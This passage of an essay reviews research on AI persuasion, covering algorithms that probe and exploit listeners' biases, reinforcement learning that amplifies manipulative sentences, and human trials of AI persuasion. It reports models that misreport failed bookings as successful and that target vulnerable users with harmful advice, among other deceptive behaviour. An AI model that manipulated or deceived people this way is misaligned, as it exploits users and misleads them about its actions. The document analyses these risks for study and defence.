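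A Bayesian who wants the three cents picks X whenever the posterior is above 0.5, whichever group they are in. The workers' choices changed much more gradually, and the two groups chose differently at the same posterior. Tang and Ho therefore fitted a model that combines the anchored rule with some randomness, so people usually but not always pick the option that looks better. Its errors on held-out data were less than half those of the Bayesian model.

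Suppose a sender wants people to choose X, and the prior is 0.4. The best scheme for Bayesians uses a red ball that implies a posterior of 0.5 and turns up 80 per cent of the time. The best scheme for the real workers used a red ball that implied a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7 and turned up only 57 to 67 per cent of the time. Here, a realistic model of people led the sender to give better evidence, as it did for the prosecutor who faced a conservative judge.

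Yu, Tang and colleagues automated the planning in *Encoding Human Behavior in Information Design through Deep Learning* (2023). One part of their system is a function that takes the prior, the listener's payoffs and a signalling scheme, and returns the probability that a person will take each action after each message. This function can be a formula, such as Bayes' rule or Tang and Ho's model, or a neural network trained on people's choices. The other part is a neural network that proposes signalling schemes. During training, the system draws random persuasion problems, calculates the sender's expected payoff from the predicted choices, and adjusts the second network to raise that payoff.

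The method recovered near-optimal schemes in problems where theorists already knew the answer. Schemes built on a learned model of people's behaviour were also more effective in experiments with people. When the model of the listener is itself a neural network, nobody has to identify a bias, because any regularity in the records that affects choices also affects the adjustments. But these schemes are small tables of probabilities. A system that writes prose would need a model of how people respond to any paragraph it might write, which is much harder to get.

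Other researchers have trained adversarial neural networks to push people's choices toward a target pattern, using recurrent networks that model how people choose. The adversaries succeeded in all three tasks tried, which involved picking between options, holding back a response and making decisions in a social game. Researchers have also fitted a model of how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to steer decisions, often without people noticing anything wrong. Although these systems steered actions in narrow tasks rather than beliefs in conversation, they worked without a theory of the biases they used.

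### Probing for an unknown bias

A sender without such records can experiment on the listener. *Bias Detection Via Signaling* (2024) describes how a sender who sees only the listener's actions can tell whether a listener who follows the linear rule has a w above or below some threshold. The sender chooses evidence that would leave a listener exactly at the threshold indifferent between two actions.

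Suppose the tenant thinks there is a 0.25 chance of a leak and calls a plumber if that belief reaches 0.60. To test for a w of 0.7, the assistant provides evidence with a correct posterior of 0.75, since

0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.60

A tenant who calls has a w of at least 0.7 (assuming someone on the borderline calls), and one who doesn't has a lower w. The sender can find w to any precision by repeating the test with different thresholds.

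A sender that also wants the tenant to call can lose calls by running these tests. Pan and colleagues study this trade-off, and the tenant's numbers come from their example. If the assistant knew that w was 0.7, it would aim for a correct posterior of 0.75 and get a call in 0.25 / 0.75 = 33 per cent of cases. If it only ever gave full proof, it would get a call in 25 per cent. If it assumed the tenant was a Bayesian, it would aim for 0.60, but the tenant's belief would reach only 0.495 and the tenant would never call.

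The obvious way to find w is binary search, which halves the range with each answer. Full proof persuades the tenant only if w is at least 0.47, so the search starts with the range from 0.47 to 1 and tries the middle, 0.73. That guess gets no call, so w must be lower. The next guesses, 0.60 and 0.67, both get calls.

Guessing too high hurts the assistant much more than guessing too low. If it guesses 0.65, it aims for a correct posterior of 0.79 and gets calls in 32 per cent of cases, less than two percentage points below the best possible. If it guesses 0.75, it aims for 0.72, the tenant's belief stops just short of 0.60, and the assistant loses all 33 percentage points. Pan and colleagues compare this to a shop that doesn't know what a customer will pay, which loses a little money if its price is slightly too low but loses the sale if its price is slightly too high.

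Their algorithm therefore works upward from the cautious end in equal steps until a guess fails. It then returns to the last guess that worked and continues with a much smaller step, the square of the previous one. For the tenant with w = 0.7, the search goes as follows:

| Step | Guesses that get a call | Guess that fails | Range left for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | None | 0.967 | 0.467 to 0.967 |
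| 1/4 | None | 0.717 | 0.467 to 0.717 |
| 1/16 | 0.529, 0.592, 0.654 | 0.717 | 0.654 to 0.717 |
| 1/256 | Eleven, up to 0.697 | 0.701 | 0.697 to 0.701 |

Suppose a round begins with w known to within ε and moves up in steps of ε². The round has at most about 1/ε steps. Each cautious guess loses at most an amount proportional to ε, so together they lose at most a fixed amount. The failed guess at the end loses about one call. Every round therefore loses roughly the same amount, however fine its steps.

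The two searches differ in the number of rounds they need. If there are T interactions in all, the assistant can stop searching once it knows w to within 1/T, because the remaining error then causes almost no loss. Binary search needs about log₂ T halvings, each of which may lose a call. The cautious search squares the uncertainty in each round, so it needs only about log₂(log₂ T) rounds. For a million interactions, binary search needs 20 halvings and the cautious search needs six rounds. Pan and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate, and that a version of the algorithm works with any finite number of states and actions.

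The algorithm assumes that the tenant's w stays the same and that the tenant never acts at random. Tang and Ho's workers didn't behave like that. If people sometimes fail to call for no particular reason, one missed call doesn't show that a guess was too high, so the assistant would have to repeat its tests.

The listener may also notice the tests. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, consider a company that charges for AI by the amount of text processed. It wants customers to go ahead with a request whether or not the AI is likely to succeed, but it doesn't know how optimistic they are. A customer could pretend to be hard to convince to get franker advice later. Li and Lin's algorithm records each response but waits a fixed number of rounds before using it. If customers care less about the future than about the present, the delay leaves them little to gain from pretending.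 The company's average loss after T rounds then shrinks towards zero at a rate of about (log T)²/T.

All of these senders have to infer beliefs from actions. A belief-change reward makes probing much easier because the designer asks the tenant for their beliefs directly. If a tenant reports moving from 0.25 to 0.60 on evidence that justifies 0.75, that single exchange gives an estimate of w = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7. If each report is off by about five percentage points, the estimate is off by about 0.14, and averaging over fifty exchanges reduces the error to 0.02.

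The myopia that Hubinger requires for market making would give less protection here than one might expect. A myopic sender ignores later rounds, so it has no reason to give up reward now to learn about its listeners. But when listeners report their beliefs, the sender's ordinary messages provide that information without any loss of reward.

### Reinforcement without a model

Training itself can find a bias with no planning or probing. Cheng and colleagues use a common set-up for training language models, in which the model maximises

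average reward − c × D(trained model ‖ original model)

The second term uses the KL divergence, here in natural units, to keep the model close to how it wrote before training. If training continued until nothing more could be gained, the probability of each message would be

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / c)

In Cheng and colleagues' runs, c is 0.01. Suppose one extra sentence, such as the leaflet's claim that nine in ten damp walls hide a leak, raises the tenant's belief by a further 0.08 without adding real evidence. Training would then multiply the odds that the model includes this sentence by e⁸, or about 3,000. A model that used it in one answer in a thousand before training would end up using it in three out of four. A rise of 0.01 would multiply the odds by only 2.7.

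Real training runs stop well before this point. But the formula shows why even a small bias can strongly affect what a system writes, and why no part of the system needs to represent the bias. It also shows how each of the four conditions works.

If the sentence raises the belief of half the tenants by 0.08 and lowers that of the other half by the same amount, its average advantage is zero and training doesn't make it more or less common. It also has no advantage if the simulated tenants don't respond to anchors. A penalty of more than 0.08 for using the sentence would make it rarer than before, provided whatever applies the penalty can recognise the sentence.

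The remaining condition, that the system must sometimes produce the message, limits what short training runs can find. Cheng and colleagues' senders practised on about 6,400 conversations each. A tactic that the original model would use once in 100,000 conversations would probably never come up, so training couldn't reinforce it. The system could still learn it gradually if milder versions of the tactic also earn reward and each one makes the next more likely.

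### What trained persuaders learned

Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,700 debate topics, with a larger Llama model as the listener. After three rounds of argument, the untrained model had shifted the listener's stance by an average of 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, and the trained model had shifted it by 0.38. Neither had much effect with a single message.

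The trained sender also did better with two listeners it had never practised on. Its three-round gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 with a Mistral model, and from 0.80 to 0.87 with a Qwen model. Cheng and You take this as evidence that the sender did not simply learn one listener's quirks. That seems reasonable, but the three listeners are similar models with similar training, and may share quirks. The choice of listener mattered far more than the training. With one message, the untrained sender shifted Mistral by 1.21 points but did not shift the Llama listener.

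Cheng and colleagues tested whether practice on biased listeners makes a sender more persuasive. Three small models acted as prosecutors in real historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. GPT-5-mini acted as the judge and was told which updating rule to follow. One version of each prosecutor practised only on judges told to follow Bayes' rule. The other practised on a mixture that also included the linear rule, motivated reasoning, the Grether rule with a and b anywhere between 0 and 2, and a preference for coherent stories. The reward was the judge's final belief in guilt minus the prior of 0.5, so the maximum reward was 0.5.

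The table shows the average change in belief when the prosecutors then faced a mixture of judges.

| Prosecutor | Before training | After practice on Bayesian judges | After practice on mixed judges | Increase from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.286 | 0.406 | 0.455 | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.348 | 0.397 | 0.443 | 12% |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.361 | 0.445 | 0.456 | 2.5% |

Mistral's increase is within the margin of error. Cheng and colleagues also used the verdicts from 446 historical court sessions to estimate a and b for the judges, then tested the prosecutors on simulated judges with those values. On these simulated judges, mixed practice helped Llama and Qwen much more, raising Llama's score from 0.257 to 0.440 and Qwen's from 0.204 to 0.344. Mistral's score fell slightly, from 0.419 to 0.390.

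It is hard to tell how much of this comes from exploiting biases. Some of the largest increases were with motivated judges, where Qwen's score rose from 0.303 to 0.410. But scores also rose with judges instructed to follow Bayes' rule, from 0.454 to 0.491 for Llama and from 0.431 to 0.493 for Qwen. If those judges had really been unbiased, skill at exploiting biases would not have helped. Mixed practice seems to have made these two models more persuasive in general.

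The "Bayesian" judges' scores are suspicious. An average change of 0.49 means the judge ended up almost certain of guilt in almost every trial. If the prior of 0.5 is right and the judge understands how the prosecutor chooses what to say, the average change has to be zero. Mistral, after practising only on these judges, scored 0.500 with them. It had learned to convince GPT-5-mini that practically any defendant was guilty, although nobody had told GPT-5-mini to be biased.

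Cheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to better presentation. The prosecutors with mixed practice pointed out causal links between pieces of evidence, anticipated the defence's arguments, and explained what weak evidence could and could not add. In one trial, Qwen admitted that a neighbour had not seen what was in the defendant's bundle, then argued that the bundle still fitted the description of the stolen bedding. After practising only on Bayesian judges, the same model had relied on words like "irrefutable" and "overwhelming". The judge's final belief was 0.999 with mixed practice and 0.860 with Bayesian-only practice, but these were different trials, so the comparison shows little.

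A good lawyer would use the same tactics with a careful judge, so using them isn't necessarily exploitation. But the story-loving judges overvalue one of these tactics, pointing out causal links. For those judges, b is a fixed number divided by the share of possible causal links that the prosecutor has not claimed. With five pieces of evidence there are twenty possible links, and a prosecutor who claims ten of them doubles b compared with claiming none, whether or not the links are real. Training would reward pointing out causal links both because it can persuade a careful judge and because story-loving judges overvalue it, and the average change in belief can't separate the two effects.

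The transcript of the bedding trial contains another possible exploit, which Cheng and colleagues don't discuss. Qwen told the court that a witness's evidence was reliable because it had a "prosecution strength" of 0.9, a number taken from annotations meant for the prosecutor. A language model that has to score a witness itself might well adopt a number it has just read, much as people did after seeing the wheel of fortune.

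### Learning whom to target

So far each bias has been common among the listeners. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, show that training can also find a rare one. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users, so they rewarded approval, not belief change. The model learned repeatedly from its best- and worst-rated conversations.

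In one setting that Williams and colleagues studied, users talk to the model as they would to a therapist. Most users reward sound advice, but some, called "gameable", reward the model for encouraging a harmful wish. Before each conversation, the model sees notes on the user's character. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from the notes and to give harmful advice only to them. When a chef said that his temper was hurting his staff and his marriage, the trained model praised him for facing the problem if the notes described him as independent. If they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

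The formula for reinforcement explains why 2 per cent is enough. When the model can tell users apart, how it answers gameable users doesn't affect its reward from everyone else. The size of the group therefore affects how quickly the model learns to exploit it, but not what it eventually learns. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, the model could also learn to identify them from arbitrary traits, from small differences in their opening messages, or from how they replied after one exchange, though some of these cues were harder to use.

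A system with a belief-change reward would have this kind of cue if it had access to the listener's prior. Which way an over-reacting tenant's belief drifts depends on whether it starts above or below 0.5, and so does the best way to exploit the tenant. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are less exposed than users, because the model usually has no information about the rater it will get.

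The experiments by Williams and colleagues also provide the best evidence that reinforcement can produce manipulation without the model planning it. The model behaved well almost all the time at first, and training relied on random variation in its answers to find ones that earned more reward. It still became harmful within a few rounds, and grew more extreme as training went on. When the trained models were given a private scratchpad, some of their reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but far more often it was a strained justification for whatever training had rewarded.

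Attempts to remove the harmful behaviour worked only in part. In another setting, users ask the model to make a booking, but the booking system fails and only the model sees the error message. The model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, which the filter didn't flag as harmful. For example, it suggested to someone who wanted a film festival pass that the subtitles might be tiring. Adding standard safety training, even as three-quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity, but those tests had barely detected the harm even before the safety training was added.

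The main weakness of these experiments is that Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerability into their simulated users. They reply that their result matters as long as a small fraction of real users would reward such answers, which is plausible.

### Whose biases would it find?

A system that practises on simulated listeners can only learn to exploit the biases those listeners have. Language models may be too rational to stand in for people. Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues found that language models predicting people's choices assume that people are more rational than they really are. A sender trained on such listeners would have few human biases to discover. A sender that planned using its own idea of how people think would make the same mistake as the assistant that assumes the tenant is a Bayesian, and would get no calls.

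Simulated listeners also make mistakes that people don't. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a small model acting as the judge calculated a 0.95 probability of guilt, then reported 0.05 and acquitted. After training to follow the Grether rule more closely, the model reached 0.92 at a point in the same trial where the rule gives 0.66 from the model's own inputs. A sender rewarded for changing such a listener's belief might learn to trigger arithmetic errors, which would be useless against a human reader.

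Some flaws look more human. Cheng and colleagues gave simulated judges the same evidence in two orders, one-third at a time. After the first third, GPT-5 convicted in 87 per cent of cases when the evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first, and in 22 per cent when it came last. That difference alone doesn't show bias, because the two sets of judges had received different evidence. But Cheng and colleagues report that the order affected the verdicts of every model they tested, even those instructed to follow Bayes' rule, under which only the total evidence counts. They see this as a tendency to stick to early impressions, similar to motivated reasoning in people. In their sample transcripts, both versions of Qwen planned to open with their strongest evidence, which would take advantage of this tendency.

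Some evidence suggests that simulated listeners can resemble real ones. In Cheng and You's study, 45 people reviewed 149 conversations and judged that the listener's stance generally moved in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. This makes the listener plausible but doesn't show that it shares people's biases. Cheng and colleagues compared simulated verdicts with historical ones. When they gave the models the values of a and b estimated for a judge, instead of a description of the judge's character, five of the seven models matched 5 to 9 percentage points more of the real verdicts. The best of the five matched 80 per cent. The other two models, both Llama, did slightly worse.

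The choice of listener matters for safety testing as well as for training. Cheng and colleagues had models play a con artist who tries to get money from another model. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to pose little risk when its target was instructed to reason like a Bayesian, but it often succeeded with other targets, especially those following the Grether rule. A developer who tested it only on rational listeners would have missed the risk to others.

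The mismatch between simulated and human listeners protects people only while developers train on simulations, and less so as the simulations improve. Developers who want the reward to reflect what people believe have good reason to fit the simulated listeners to human data, or to ask real users for their beliefs. Either change would also bring human biases into training, where the system could learn to exploit them.

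## What have experiments with people shown?

Researchers have measured how conversations with AI changed the views of more than 100,000 people. In most of these trials, they told an existing model to persuade people and recorded the result, so the model could not learn from the participants. But the largest trial used people's belief changes to choose what the AI said.

### Choosing replies by their effect on people

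Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, paired 76,977 British adults with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model that argued for a position the experimenters had assigned, and rated it again. Commercial models such as GPT-4o and Grok 3 moved average final agreement by 9 to 12 points, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

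Hackenburg and colleagues then built something close to a direction reward. They trained a reward model, a second copy of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o to predict at each turn how much a reply would change the participant's belief. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote at least twelve candidate replies per turn and sent the one predicted to change the participant's belief most. This raised the effect of two Llama models from 7.3 points to about 9.6. The smaller one, which can run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their twelve candidates were too similar for the choice to matter.

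Choosing among replies is a much weaker method than reinforcement learning. If a model would use some tactic in one reply in a thousand, the chance that at least one of twelve candidates contains it is 1.2 per cent, so even a reward model that always scored the tactic highest could make it only twelve times as common. Reinforcement learning could in theory make it several hundred times as common. Hackenburg and colleagues also regard their gain as a lower bound, because the reward model compared only replies written under the same instructions and never chose between persuasion strategies.

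### Persuasiveness and accuracy

A language model with web search checked the 466,769 factual claims in these conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made a model more persuasive usually also made it less accurate. The table gives both effects in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
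|---|---|---|
| Llama models, reward model chooses replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models, trained to copy the most persuasive conversations | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o, version of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Larger Llama model, told to make up information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

It seems more likely that false claims are a by-product of making more claims than that they persuade better than true ones. As the last row of the table shows, telling the model to fabricate made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims also did not predict persuasion once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims.

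When told to concentrate on facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Participants therefore received about twice as many true claims and at least four times as many false ones. A direction reward would encourage this, because it gives the model no incentive to stop making claims when it runs out of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by 16 points, or 26 points if they initially disagreed, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

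### Do people respond to evidence or to volume?

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight different sets of instructions. Instructing them to provide information worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply instructing them to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on questions and sympathetic listening, both did worse than the simple instruction, although psychologists have recommended them. Tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

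These results may mean that people respond to evidence. If listeners mainly defended their identity or believed what suited them, appeals to values and feelings should have persuaded them more than facts did. Hackenburg and colleagues connect their results to a "quasi-Bayesian" account of political persuasion, in which voters change their views more when a message contains more information and when they knew less beforehand.

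The other reading is that people respond to the number of claims without weighing them. The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with human persuaders, including four world champion debaters, in conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than that. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the experimenters held the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

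The number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the feeling that the other side had made things up, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

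None of this proves that people were updating wrongly. A reader who can't check the claims, but knows that four in five are true, should give them all the same discounted weight. The stronger reason to suspect bias is that the AI could produce a long list of supporting claims for whichever side it had to argue, so a listener who understood this would learn little from the list's length. Many claims about one policy also rest on the same few facts, so people who treat them as independent will change their beliefs too much, like the tenant who heard one detector reading three times.

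Hackenburg and colleagues leave three explanations open. Each claim may add a little persuasion, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given person, or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. Only the last is clearly a bias. Neither their data nor the earlier trial's can distinguish the three, because nobody can calculate how far a paragraph about immigration policy should move someone's agreement on a 100-point scale.

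### Conspiracy theories

The questions in experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to having a correct answer. Participants rate their confidence that a statement is true, which is a probability, and most of the statements are false.

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant had described and believed. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, far more than corrections usually achieve. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, looked for the cause by removing one feature of the conversation at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people. The effect survived when they:

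- told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds;
- presented the conversation as a debate;
- told the AI to inform instead of persuade;
- halved the length of its replies;
- replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the participant's reasons.

Of the changes the experimenters tried, only telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments weakened the effect substantially. They had selected people with high ratings, so some decline in their ratings could have happened by chance. To account for this, they had a control group talk about something else, such as cats and dogs.

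These results favour the evidence reading. Relevant facts moved people who believe conspiracy theories toward the truth, even though such people are supposed to be prime examples of motivated reasoning and confirmation bias. The finding on length also counts against sheer volume as the explanation, although halving a reply is a much milder change than cutting it from 294 words to 55. But evidence may not be the whole explanation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that AI also reduced belief in theories about very recent events, including an assassination attempt on Donald Trump, when there was no large body of corrective evidence to cite.

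The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told the AI to argue for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100, and the share of the AI's claims that were clearly false.

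| Persuader | Change when arguing against | Change when arguing for | False claims when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 12% | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 5% | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 | 4% | 6% |

If the theory is false, a participant who began at 55 and moved by the average amount in the first row gives an accuracy reward of −0.52 bits when misled and +0.34 when corrected. The size reward is 0.056 bits for the misleading conversation and 0.042 for the accurate one, so a designer who used it would have rewarded the falsehoods slightly more. User approval would have been no better a guide, because participants rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

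It is hard to tell whether the misled participants were biased, because fabricated evidence from a trusted source would mislead a Bayesian too. The participants thought the AI was trying to be right. The experimenters had picked its side at random, so the side it took was not evidence of which side was right, and a listener who knew this would have been more careful.

Two results suggest that the participants' beliefs remained responsive to evidence. Requiring the AI to be accurate cut its misleading effect by about two-thirds but left its corrective effect nearly unchanged. When the AI later corrected its false claims, belief in the theory fell to about 6 points below its starting level. People with a strong confirmation bias would have misread much of the correction as support for the theory. However, these participants also learned that the AI had misled them, which gave them good reason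 to discount its earlier claims.

### Do manipulative tactics help?

If AI persuades by exploiting biases, a model that uses manipulative tactics should change more beliefs than one that doesn't. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested this for Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, or read cards with one-sided arguments.

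The evaluation counts people who showed either of two kinds of belief change. Belief strengthening means someone who was neutral or already on the AI's side moved further that way. A belief flip means someone on the other side crossed the midpoint. Neither measure accounts for how far a person moved, so going from 49 to 51 is a flip, but the larger move from 10 to 45 is not. Akbulut and colleagues report how much more likely each outcome was after a conversation with the AI than after reading the cards.

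Some participants talked to a version of Gemini that was explicitly instructed to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. Others talked to a version that had the same goal but was told not to deceive. In the policy conversations, the first version used at least one such cue in 30 per cent of its replies and the second in 9 per cent, but the two were about equally effective. The first version did strengthen more beliefs about investments and flip more beliefs about supplements.

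Individual cues also had no consistent relation to belief change. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on the listener's surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and people may have changed their beliefs less after appeals to fear or guilt because the model used those appeals when they were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct for multiple comparisons.

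In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found even less connection. Their PUPPET dataset contains 1,035 conversations in which people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or whether to start investing. In most conditions the model had a hidden aim, which was either beneficial or harmful, such as making the user dependent on it. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved up or down by an average of about 16 points.

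Shen and colleagues applied four published methods for judging manipulation or persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had no significant correlation with the size of the belief change, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Random differences between a person's two ratings would weaken any such correlation, but they can't be the main reason, because when language models read the same conversations and predicted the final ratings, the correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.38 to 0.46. The conversations therefore contain information about how far people will move that the four methods don't capture. A reward model could learn to use that information without anyone knowing which tactics it was rewarding.

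Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, measured choices instead of stated probabilities. Their 233 participants rated four options, one good and three harmful, for a financial or emotional problem before and after talking to an AI. A neutral agent tried to help, a manipulative agent had a hidden aim, and a third agent had the same aim plus a list of established psychological tactics.

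In the financial problems, 61 per cent of decisions shifted toward a harmful option with the manipulative agent, 60 per cent with the manipulative agent that also had a list of tactics, and 28 per cent with the neutral agent. (The abstract gives 62 and 36 per cent for the manipulative and neutral agents.) In the emotional problems, the figures were 42, 42 and 13 per cent. The hidden aim therefore made a large difference, while adding the list made almost none. The list may even have made the hidden aim easier to notice. In the financial problems, 29 per cent of participants who met the agent with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13 per cent for the plain manipulative agent.

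These three studies show that naming tactics in a prompt adds little, but they are only weak evidence against the idea that models change beliefs through people's biases. A model given only a hidden aim may use some of the tactics anyway. More importantly, the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues tracked are forms of emotional and social pressure. They don't include anchoring, repeating a report or selecting which true facts to present, and a conversation could rely on all three without triggering a manipulation detector.

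### Trials closer to a single bias

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people each made about 20 judgements with help from an AI that labelled information as true or false. A deceptive label was more persuasive when the AI explained it, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Valdemar Danry and colleagues reported a similar result at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2025. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model would predict this, since only a deceptive sender is free to pick the explanation that fits best.

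In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues found that short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with people made their political views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbot also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence, which is one of the three kinds of overconfidence that Moore and Healy distinguished. Rathje and colleagues attribute the change in political views mainly to the one-sided facts the chatbot presented, and people's enjoyment of the conversation to its validation of them. Their participants thus resemble the simulated user whom Chandra and colleagues' chatbot misled by selecting which true data to present.

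*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a similar effect on people's judgements of their own conflicts. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, an AI that took the user's side made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. The experiments can't show that this added certainty was excessive, because nobody knows who was right in a real quarrel.

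People may also resist persuasion less because they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. Being more persuaded for this reason looks like an error, because the strength of an argument doesn't depend on whether whoever makes it can be persuaded. However, the replies depended on what participants wrote, so the two groups did not read exactly the same arguments.

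Warnings can test whether people misjudge the speaker. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning gave participants some protection against a model that then tried to change their views. But when Costello and colleagues told people that the AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, the warning made little difference. One explanation is that listeners who know a speaker's motive discount weak or selective arguments but still accept strong ones, as a Bayesian would. The trials differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

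### Persuasion in ordinary use

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a set topic with a persuasive AI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it as they would any other. After four weeks, the chatbot began covertly arguing with some of them about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It raised the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation, and always argued against the user's view.

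After eight weeks, the covert arguments had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation on the subject shifted another group's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote, the difference would be between 1 and 21 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that 40 per cent of the users never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, it averaged only about 0.06 standard deviations among them, so a passing remark must persuade much less than a full argument. Secrecy alone does not explain the small effect, because when Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that covertly favoured it, attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard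 deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

This limits what a persuasive chatbot can achieve if it can only act when its subject comes up. A system with a direction reward might steer conversations toward the subject, since that would earn it more reward. A system rewarded for changing beliefs about whatever the user asks would not need a particular subject to come up.

Even when persuasion is open, its effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after they talked to the AI, its effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A reward computed right after the conversation would count the full 12.9.

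### The missing experiment

No study has yet trained a model on human belief change and then tested which biases it used. Hackenburg and colleagues' trial comes closest, because its reward model learned from people's reactions and then chose what other people read. The analysis covered the number and accuracy of claims in the chosen replies, but not whether those replies contained more anchors, repeated the same evidence in new words or put the strongest point first. Wei and colleagues did use reinforcement learning and found that misleading tactics increased most against stubborn listeners, but their listeners were simulated.

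The usual measurements, one rating before a conversation and one after, would also make such biases hard to see. But asking more often may anchor people to their earlier answers. For this reason, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a trial of spoken conversations, uses a single question about the main belief and hides it among unrelated ones. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* instead asks for a belief at every turn of 255 dialogues with GPT-5. The test for excess movement needs this kind of record, but GPT-5 ran on its default settings and had not learned from these listeners.

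## Can the reward be repaired?

The most direct repair is to reward accuracy instead of belief change. The assistant would then lose 0.076 bits on average, instead of gaining 0.224, for passing on a weak detector reading to the over-reacting tenant with b = 3, so training would push it to play the reading down.

### Rewarding the reader's accuracy

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, built a training method on this idea. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can then make calibrated forecasts on related questions. Training works as follows:

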